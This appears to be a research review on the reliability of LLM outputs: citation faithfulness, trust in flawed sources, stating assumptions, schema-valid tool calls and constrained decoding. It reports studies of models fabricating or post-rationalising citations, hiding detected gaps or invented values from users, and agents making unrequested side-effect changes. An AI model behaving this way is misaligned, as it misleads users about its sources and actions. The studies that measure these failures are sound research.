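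A model may also answer from memory and only then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The citation looks the same as one the model used to find the answer, so researchers have to alter the sources to detect post-rationalisation.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

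The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. This shows that matching words can be enough to make the model cite a passage. The test was designed to induce this error, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better, in an experiment large enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points.

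*OmniTrace* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by estimating which parts of the input a model relied on while writing, then testing the effect of hiding them. For audio, hiding those parts affected the output 3.1 times as much as hiding the same number of parts the model had cited. The ratio was 1.7 for documents, and there was no difference for video.

As with a proof, a reader can check whether a passage supports a claim without knowing how the model found it. The greater danger is that a search for passages that fit an answer can easily miss those that contradict it. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents an interface that shows excerpts that contradict a claim alongside those that support it.

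### Whether the source deserves trust

A model can quote a source accurately and draw the right conclusion from it, but the source may be wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested whether models notice impossible statistics in a source. In one case, an analyst estimated customer retention from 2,400 customers and gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple random sample of that size, the interval should be about 73.3% to 76.7%.

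When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a claim with impossible statistics to review, it found the flaw every time. But models largely ignored the flaw when the claim was one of four conflicting messages in a workplace discussion. Adding valid statistics to a description of a plausible method made a source more influential, and adding impossible statistics had about 74% as much effect. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15% of its reasoning traces and still endorsed the source in about two thirds of those.

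The researchers also gave models a checklist of the exact statistical flaws to look for. They conclude that this only made models more sceptical in general, because it lowered trust in valid statistics too. But for some models, reliance on flawed sources fell more than reliance on valid ones. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the source) to 1 (adopting its estimate), Claude Opus 4.5's reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for sources with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. However, a user could write such a checklist only if they already knew what was wrong.

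### Does asking for sources make answers more correct?

Asking a model for sources can make bad citations more common if it has no sources to consult. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models that had to answer from memory. Among models trained to follow instructions, an estimated 34.2% of responses to the plain question contained a citation that was invented or didn't support the claim. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, this rose to 73.7%.

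Longer answers don't explain most of the increase, because the rate was 28 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for a thorough answer of similar length. But responses also contained more citations when the prompt asked for them, and each one was another chance to make an error. A third of the questions had no correct citation, and the study didn't include any of the leading commercial models. Telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly reduced the share of responses with any citation from 68% to 32%.

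Requiring citations can also make answers worse when the evidence is available. In *OmniTrace*, asking Qwen2.5-Omni to add a citation after each sentence lowered its accuracy on questions about videos from 72.3% to 55.3%. The model seems to have had trouble with the format, since 32 of the 120 audio responses that cited a time span copied the example in the instructions. Yeginbergen and colleagues report that their small models often left out citations on yes/no questions, and scored higher when allowed to do so than when required to cite.

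Access to sources helps more. Amani and colleagues took questions that had led a model to search the web and had it answer them again without searching. A model judge scored the answers' factual accuracy out of 5.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Three of the four models were more accurate with search. The scores are rough, since the judge came within one point of human annotators only 67% to 77% of the time. The benefit comes from having the sources, and none of these experiments found that requiring models to cite them made answers more accurate. The main reason to ask for citations is therefore that someone will check them.

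### How often readers open the sources

Few readers check the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users and found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, in only 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

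Chatbot users check references somewhat more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people checked ChatGPT's references the most, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Users were highly satisfied with nearly all the systems, including some with less accurate references.

Citations can raise trust even if few people open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers less when the citations were random.

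*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, although they still accepted some wrong answers. More careful people may be more likely to open a source, which could account for part of the difference.

Click rates are low partly because opening a source takes effort. Quoting the exact text beside the claim removes that step, but the reader of the aspirin advice would still have to notice that the quotation gives no starting date.

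## What is gained by making a model state its assumptions?

When a model states its assumptions, the user can catch an answer to the wrong question, which can happen even when the steps are valid and the citations are accurate. There is little direct evidence that asking for assumptions makes the answer more correct.

An assumption here is something that the answer depends on but that neither the question nor the evidence settles. Four kinds are common:

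| Kind | Example | What the model has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quantity | Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many are left? | How many she had |
| Ambiguous word | How much did the company make last year? | Whether "make" means revenue or profit |
| Premise that may be false | Why did our sales fall after we changed the logo? | That sales fell |
| Default | What is the legal drinking age? | Which country the user means |

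Suppose a user asks when to pay an invoice dated 03/04/2026 that is due in 30 days. If the date means 3 April, the answer is 3 May. If it means 4 March, as it would on an American invoice, the answer is 3 April. A model that replies "3 May" has done the arithmetic correctly, but the user may pay a month late. If the reply adds "assuming the invoice is dated 3 April", the user can see the assumption and is better placed than the model to check it, perhaps by looking at the sender's address.

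Incomplete questions are common even in benchmarks. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a model to classify the questions in several widely used sets and found that 16% to over 50% were underspecified. Models did better after the researchers rewrote these questions in full. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports gains of 3.2 to 6.6 points in English and 7.8 to 21.7 in Korean from spelling out what people had left out of questions about images. These gains come from having the right information, so a model that states its own guess gets them only if the guess is right or the user corrects it.

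### Finding what is missing

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether models can work out what they need to know. They took solvable problems in logic, planning and school mathematics, removed one piece of information, and had the model choose a question to ask from a list. The problem about Janet's eggs is one of their examples:

y = x₀ − x₁, x₁ = 1

Here x₀ is the number of eggs at the start, x₁ is the number eaten and y is the number left. The right choice is to ask for x₀, because y can't be calculated without it. Asking for x₁ is useless because the problem already gives it, and "No questions needed" is wrong because x₀ is missing. Each incomplete problem has at least one variable that would make it solvable, so there is an objectively right choice.

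| Right question chosen | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in equations | Mathematics in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Conventional search program | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The mathematics problems were smaller, averaging 3.5 variables against 38 for logic, which probably explains much of the difference. Being able to solve the complete problem wasn't enough for a model to find the right question. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its score hardly changed. The models also seldom recognised that a planning problem was incomplete. Given the option of replying "not sure", three of them used it in 0.7% to 4.6%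 of cases, although it was the right reply in 41.8%.

Missing information can also make reasoning much longer without making it more useful. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew from an average of 1,226 tokens to 3,246, yet it pointed out that information was missing in only 16.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which has no thinking phase, wrote about 200 tokens whether or not the number was removed, and pointed out the omission in 46.9% of cases. The reasoning model o1 did better than both, at 55.7%.

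The reasoning models often noticed the gap early but carried on, rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer open models, tested on the *QuestBench* word problems and a second benchmark. The models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning traces. When they answered anyway, they tended to make up a typical value, such as a common number of students on a campus, and calculate with it. A user who saw only the final answer would not know that the model had noticed the gap or made up a value.

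The researchers then trained four models by rewarding them for stopping once they found the gap. The traces became 44% shorter and the models guessed less often on unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones fell by about 3 points.

### Gaps that models detect but don't mention

Models can often identify a problem with a question when asked to look for one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on image-based tasks that contained a hidden flaw, such as an absent object or a contradiction. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.5% when asked about the flaw directly and 31.5% when it had to notice it unprompted.

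Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap in ten older models. Most of them recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity. When they just had to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. This is a good argument for asking about assumptions explicitly. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so asking will produce false alarms too.

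In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models state an assumption unprompted. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version asked only about "this chief". The models asked for the missing detail in 33.7% of the incomplete cases, probably because "this chief" obviously refers to something the user left out. The models answered the other 471, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

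Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) named what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. The researchers searched for set phrases, which may have missed some of these answers, and their prompt asked for concise answers. Cautious words such as "might" were also a poor sign of guessing, since they appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones.

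### False premises

A question with a false premise can look complete, so nothing prompts the model to request more information. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions at five levels of forcefulness, from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the most forceful wording, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Some of those failures may reflect compliance with the user's request for an article supporting the claim.

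The researchers also read 240 responses in which two models supported a false claim, and found that the reasoning contained doubts in 57% of them. Yet models gave fewer neutral answers when reasoning was turned on, so doubts in the reasoning don't reliably appear in the answer. Models were more accurate when the wording was neutral, so a user who isn't sure of a premise does better to ask first whether it is true.

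### Asking or assuming

A model that notices a gap can ask about it, or choose an interpretation and say so. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, compared different instructions using a simulated user who had one particular interpretation in mind. These are GPT-5.4's results on ambiguous factual questions, with averages per conversation:

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns | Final accuracy |
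|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 63.5% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 59.8% |
| Prompt refined on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 64.7% |

Telling the model to ask questions prevented most wrong assumptions, but it then kept asking about things it had already raised or the user had already settled. The experiment probably understates the harm from silent assumptions, because the researchers designed the simulated user to spot and correct each wrong one. Real users may not notice an assumption that the model doesn't state.

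Asking early is more valuable when a mistake would be hard to undo. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 paid freelance software jobs so that a model could question a simulated client before writing any code but not afterwards. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the tests in 67% of the jobs. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also completed more jobs (correlation 0.89), though more capable models may simply be better at both.

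Agents often don't ask for missing information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a finding that they tend to make up missing values for a tool instead. According to *AM-Bench* (2026), the rate of asking can depend heavily on the software that runs the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of cases with one such program and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. *AM-Bench* also estimates that receiving the requested information would have raised success by 17.4 points more when part of the goal was missing than when the goal was ambiguous.

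### Which assumptions matter

Any answer depends on a great many assumptions, and a model can list harmless ones while leaving out the one that decides the answer. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, presents a system that lists the assumptions in code a model has written. A design choice counts as an assumption only if it meets three conditions:

- The prompt doesn't state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
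- An alternative would also fit the prompt but would make the program behave differently.

Even under this rule, 180 vaguely worded programming tasks had an average of 3.8 assumptions each. Routine input-checking choices came up in 86% of tasks and security choices in only 3%, but a single security choice can matter more than all the others. For example, a login system that stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method, can pass all its functional tests. A developer who sees MD5 in the list of assumptions can reject it, and the coding system then rewrites only the code that depends on that choice.

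The lists of assumptions that models give are unreliable. Wu scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious assumptions. The best open-model setup scored 0.66 when it had to name the same design choices as the reference list.

Models may also identify the wrong kind of gap. Su and Cardie's models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than human annotators did, and to missing scope, such as the period or population in question, less often. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a small study, compared the first and final versions of questions that three researchers had put to a research agent. Yet scope was what these users most often left out, and it was missing from 45% of the first versions that left something out.

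One can test whether an assumption matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions and scored the new answers against the original question. One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with an inhaled drug. When they removed the mention of the operation, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema, and the answer kept its perfect score when they removed the severity.

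A user can test whether an assumption matters by starting a new conversation and stating the alternative as a fact. Changing the invoice date to 4 March moves the payment date by a month, so the answer depends on that assumption. This test works even if the model listed its assumptions after reaching the answer. But the user has to think of the assumption first, and some assumptions affect the answer only in combination. Answers can also vary when the same prompt is repeated, so the user may need several tries to be sure.

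Formal methods can expose gaps that nobody has thought to list. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models doing legal reasoning often reached conclusions by adding assumptions that the text didn't support, while formal solvers tended to leave the same kind of case undecided because a condition was missing.

### Whether the answers become more correct

The closest thing to direct evidence is discouraging. Wen and colleagues gave three research agents complete and incomplete versions of the same questions. Reports on the incomplete questions met the user's needs less well, but how often their citations supported their claims didn't change significantly. In most cases, the agents gave no indication that anything was missing. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that didn't acknowledge the gap.

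This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because the agents may have noticed mainly the more serious gaps. The benchmark also scored only the first report, so it left out the main benefit of stating assumptions, which is that a user can correct them. When the researchers replaced a species name with "a fungus", one agent explained that it would cover two possible interpretations, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user could have replied with the species name.

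Dutta and colleagues did include later turns, and found that a prompt that made GPT-5.4 consider whether it needed to ask a follow-up question changed final accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.3 points on three benchmarks. But none of these studies compared the same questions with and without a request to state assumptions while also letting real users respond.

The likely benefit therefore depends on the user. Suppose a model interprets a question correctly with probability p. If it is wrong, it names the decisive assumption with probability m, and the user then notices and corrects it with probability r. If the model always answers correctly once it has the right interpretation, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

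p + (1 − p)mr

With p = 0.7, m = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this is 82%, compared with 70% if the model states no assumptions. If the list is so long that r falls to 0.2, it is only 73%. At 3.8 assumptions per task, a project of 20 such tasks would have 76 to read. Few people open cited sources, so probably few would read a list that long. *HiddenLens* (2026) has the model record what could go wrong if each assumption is false and a question that would settle it, which might help a reader find the few that need an answer.

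## What does a schema-valid tool call guarantee?

A schema-valid tool call has the right fields, with values of the right type and within the permitted range. It may still name the wrong tool, contain the wrong values or do something the user didn't want. Requiring a fixed format can also lower accuracy, mainly when it limits how much the model can reason before answering.

### A call and its schema

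A tool is a function that other software runs for a model, such as one that searches for flights or adds an event to a calendar. The model only writes the tool call, which is text that names the tool and gives the values it needs. The software reads this text and runs the tool.

A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that the text must have. Developers often write schemas for JSON, a common format for data. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested small models on calls with this structure:

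```
{
  "tool": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Budget meeting",
    "date": "2026-12-10",
    "start_time": "14:00",
    "duration_minutes": 180,
    "attendee": "Leo",
    "topic": "budget"
  }
}
```

Ray's schema requires all of these fields, forbids any others and fixes the tool's name. Its rules for the values are looser:

| Field | Rule | A wrong value that passes |
|---|---|---|
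| Date | Four digits, two digits, two digits, with hyphens | 2026-13-45 |
| Start time | Two digits, a colon, two digits | 99:99 |
| Duration | A whole number of at least 1 | 180 for a half-hour meeting |
| Attendee | Any text | Someone who doesn't exist |

In one of Ray's cases, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but wrote 180 for the duration. The call passes the schema, so a calendar would accept it and block out three hours.

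A stricter schema could rule out the impossible date and time, but a schema written in advance can't require a duration of 30, because the right duration depends on the user's request.

### How a decoder enforces a schema

Software can check a call after the model has written it and ask for another if it breaks the schema. Constrained decoding prevents the error instead, by blocking every token that would break the schema. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability p. The decoder sets the probability of invalid tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. The new probability of a valid token t is

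q(t | text so far) = p(t | text so far) / Σ p(u | text so far)

where the sum runs over all valid tokens u.

Suppose the model is about to write the duration and gives a 60% probability to "30", 20% to "180" and 20% to a quotation mark, which would start text instead of a number. The decoder blocks the quotation mark, which raises the other two to 75% and 25%. This prevents the type error, but "30" is still only three times as likely as "180".

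Masking checks only whether each token keeps the output valid so far, so it can distort the choice between complete outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The format permits 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, and the model picks each digit at random.

| String | No constraint | Masking | Sampling only from valid strings |
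|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

With masking, half of the outputs are 00000, because either first digit is valid and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0. If the model instead wrote complete strings freely and the software threw away the invalid ones, each of the 17 valid strings would appear equally often. But retrying can take a very long time when few outputs are valid.

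Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid output, and used its estimates to adjust the token probabilities. On average, the distance from the ideal distribution (measured by KL divergence) was four to five times smaller than with masking alone. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while an existing method that corrects the distortion by repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

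The guarantee of valid output also depends on the model finishing the call. If it reaches its token limit partway through, the text breaks off and the software can't parse it.

### Valid calls that are wrong

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book of measurements on open models, shows that a schema can do little for correctness. Three models answered questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares the function and values in each call with the expected ones but doesn't run the call.

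| Model | Valid calls, schema not enforced → enforced | Correct calls, schema not enforced → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% |

With the schema enforced, every call was valid, but more than 40% of each model's calls were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Verma suggests the gain in correct calls came from calls that already had the right content in a form the software couldn't read.

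A schema-valid tool call can still be wrong, because sometimes the model should call no tool. When none of the available functions suited the request, Mistral-7B still called one 54% of the time, compared with 21% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.5% for Qwen3-8B.

### Checks on values and effects

Catching the three-hour meeting requires checks beyond the schema. The simplest are rules about values, such as rejecting dates that don't exist and flagging any meeting longer than two hours. The two-hour limit would catch 180 minutes but not 60. A rule that checks whether the duration appears in the user's request would catch both, but it would also flag a correct call if the user had written "half an hour".

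Software can also look values up, for example to check that Leo is in the user's address book or that a flight is in the airline's database for the chosen day. If the address book lists two people called Leo, the user has to choose between them. But a lookup doesn't show whether a real flight is the one the user wanted.

A dry run shows what a call would change without changing it. Here it could show "Thursday 10 December, 14:00 to 17:00, with Leo", where the mistake is easier to see than in the number 180. This helps only if the user reads the result, so dry runs are best kept for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as refunds.

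The most direct check compares the resulting state with the goal. After the call, the calendar should contain one new event with the right details, and nothing else should have changed. A benchmark's designers write down the right result in advance. In ordinary use nobody does this, but software can still check the known parts of the goal, for instance that a refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid.

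Side effects need a separate check. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that agent benchmarks often count a run as successful even if the agent made extra changes. Its benchmark lists the changes an agent may make and counts all others as collateral damage, even in runs that reached the goal. It looks for these changes in the record of the run, so it should also catch ones that the agent later reversed. If an agent moves the wrong meeting and then moves it back, the final calendar looks right, but the people invited may have received two confusing emails.

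### How well models do when the outcome counts

Several benchmarks use checks of this kind. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), τ-bench compares the final database with the intended one, ToolSandbox also looks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events, and AppWorld checks the final state for task completion and unintended changes.

In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a model acts as a customer service agent that has to follow a policy manual, talk to a simulated customer and use tools to do things like change bookings. On *τ²-Bench Airline*, a leaderboard from OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to different models, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on 29 October 2026 with 79.9%, so even the leading model failed about one task in five.

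Some failures on such tests may be caused by flaws in the tests. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original benchmark have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

Scoring rules can also change between versions of a benchmark. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes how τ²-bench originally scored retail tasks by the final database and by whether the agent gave the required information. In March 2026, a new version replaced the second check on most retail tasks with statements for a language model to judge, though only 40 tasks include such statements. The new version also changed some tasks, so scores are comparable only within a version.

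Results on other benchmarks vary widely. Claude Opus 4.8 led LLM Stats' *Toolathlon*, a leaderboard for tasks that require several tools, with 59.9% in June 2026. That month, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* listed 83.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on 1,000 tasks with real tools. MCP-Atlas scores the facts in the final answer instead of the resulting state. The models' developers also tested them with different software, so the 0.3-point difference doesn't show which model is better.

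### Does a fixed format make answers less accurate?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, which started a long dispute. One cause was the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to give the last letters of several names in JSON mode, it put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it answered without reasoning first. On some classification tasks, a strict format helped, perhaps by limiting the possible answers.

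Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which offered both JSON mode (valid JSON with any fields) and enforcement of a complete schema:

| Task | Free text | Format requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

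Enforcing the schema did at least as well as asking for the format on all three tasks, which is a reason to doubt that enforcement was the problem. But results varied by several points between prompts, so the smaller differences mean little.

*Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply for dottxt, a company that sells structured-output software, objects that Tam and colleagues used different prompts for free text and JSON. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. The score for the same recorded free-text responses also depended on how answers were extracted. It was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

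Kurt then reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on shuffled objects. The last-letters gain was about six of 150 questions. By McNemar's test, that is significant only if structured output got no question wrong that unstructured output got right. Kurt's schema also limited the answer to four capital letters, which ruled out some wrong answers. The reruns are good evidence that structured output need not lower accuracy, but only weak evidence that it raises it.

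#### The cost of asking for a format

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open models on competition mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats, with and without enforcement. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free text in 72 of the 144 comparisons and significantly higher in 4. If formats made no difference, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction.

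Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

The likely reason is that models wrote less. Structured responses were shorter than free-text ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers became wrong most often when response length changed most. This fits the earlier evidence that written steps help on problems like these.

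Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. On average, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 for both GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, because it often wrote a placeholder saying that it would solve the problem. Enforcing JSON did not lower its accuracy on the same problems.

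#### A proof that enforcement can't hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't make a right answer less likely under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning stay the same, and the decoder constrains only the final answer. Let Y* be the right answer, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step towards it. Masking divides the probability of each token by the Z for that step, so

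P(Y* with masking) = P(Y* without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never more than 1, so masking either raises the probability of the right answer or leaves it unchanged. If a model without masking has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 20% chance of producing an invalid token at one step, masking that step raises the chance of the right answer to 60/80, or 75%. Masking also distorts the relative probabilities of the binary strings, but it doesn't make any valid string less likely.

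The proof assumes that the right answer satisfies the constraint. It also counts a right answer as wrong if software can't extract it. That makes sense for a tool call, but a person would accept the same answer written in a sentence. Because the proof holds the reasoning fixed, it doesn't cover a format that changes how the model reasons.

In experiments with eleven open models, the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from what Nguyen and colleagues call validity constraints, which enforce a known property of the answer. For example, if the answer must have exactly four letters, the model can't stop after three. With the same reasoning, combining format and validity constraints raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on the last-letters task from 62.9% to 68.7%, and Qwen3-8B's from 69.4% to 72.4%. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints suited to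 the target code helped a small model more than a large one.

#### Why the results disagree

Verma reached almost the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues. On 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs and thinking turned off, asking for JSON had a small or positive effect, and most of the drop in accuracy came from enforcing the format.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
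| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points. This is compatible with the proof, because the same formula applies to a whole response, including any reasoning in it. Masking can't make a response less likely if it already fits the enforced format, so the only right answers that enforcement can lose are those that broke the format. If nothing else differed between the two conditions, at least 25 of the 80.5 points Llama scored without enforcement must have come from such answers.

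A model asked for JSON might work through the problem in ordinary text and add the JSON at the end, and a lenient scorer would accept the answer. A decoder that enforces JSON from the first token would prevent the model from writing that text first. If the schema also had no field for reasoning, the model would have to answer directly.

In Ray's results, the measured effect of enforcing a schema depended heavily on whether the scorer accepted malformed output. Three models with fewer than two billion parameters answered simple questions, either with a request for JSON or with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer. When right answers counted even in malformed JSON, enforcement lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. When only answers that software could use counted, accuracy went from 12.0% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, enforcement lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3% when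 right answers in malformed JSON counted, and raised it from 3.3% to 5.3% when only usable answers did.

Lee and colleagues also accepted answers from malformed output, so scoring alone doesn't explain why their results differ from Verma's on how asking for JSON affects accuracy. The task and prompt probably matter too. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off. On Lee and colleagues' competition problems, asking for JSON lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 6.5. On Verma's easier problems, asking raised its accuracy by 4.2 points and enforcement lowered it by 1.2. The effect also varies widely between models. When Lee and colleagues enforced JSON in mathematics, accuracy fell by about 4 points on average across their six models, but by almost 11 for SmolLM3-3B.

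In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote valid JSON in all 200 cases when simply asked, and 91.5% of its calls were right. When the decoder enforced the schema, only 48.0% were right, and in 102 of the 104 failures the only mistake was a wrong duration. This drop is hard to explain. Ray attributes it to the limited capacity of small models, but if the decoder had allowed every call the model wrote when asked, enforcing the schema would have changed nothing. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt, or the field order and spacing, which a decoder may restrict even if a validator ignores them.

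The evidence gives less reason to worry about enforcing a schema on tool calls. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their findings to function calling, where a schema describes what a correct call must contain as well as its format. With enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points on word problems but none on Verma's function calls. Its calls were already valid, so the decoder had nothing to block.

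#### Reasoning first, format second

When a task requires reasoning, the best-supported remedy is to let the model reason before the format applies. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely, then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with answering directly in the format, and lowered it in 2. Turning on thinking improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid it. They let the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, and the decoder then enforces the format. In their later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

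## Can reasoning be written so that a machine can check it?

A computer can check every inference in an argument if the argument is written in a formal language, and in 2026 computers did this for proofs millions of lines long. Two weaker checks are easier to apply. A computer can run a calculation that the model has written as a program, or a trained model can score steps written in ordinary prose. None of these checks shows that the argument answers the question the user had in mind.

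### Models that score each step

A step verifier, or process reward model, is trained to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is right. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition problems. They trained a verifier to predict these labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. A solution with ten steps at 97% each would score 74%.

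The researchers then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The solution with the highest score had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when a verifier trained only on final answers chose the solution, and 69.6% for the most common answer. These figures are based only on final answers, so they don't show how many of the chosen solutions had valid steps.

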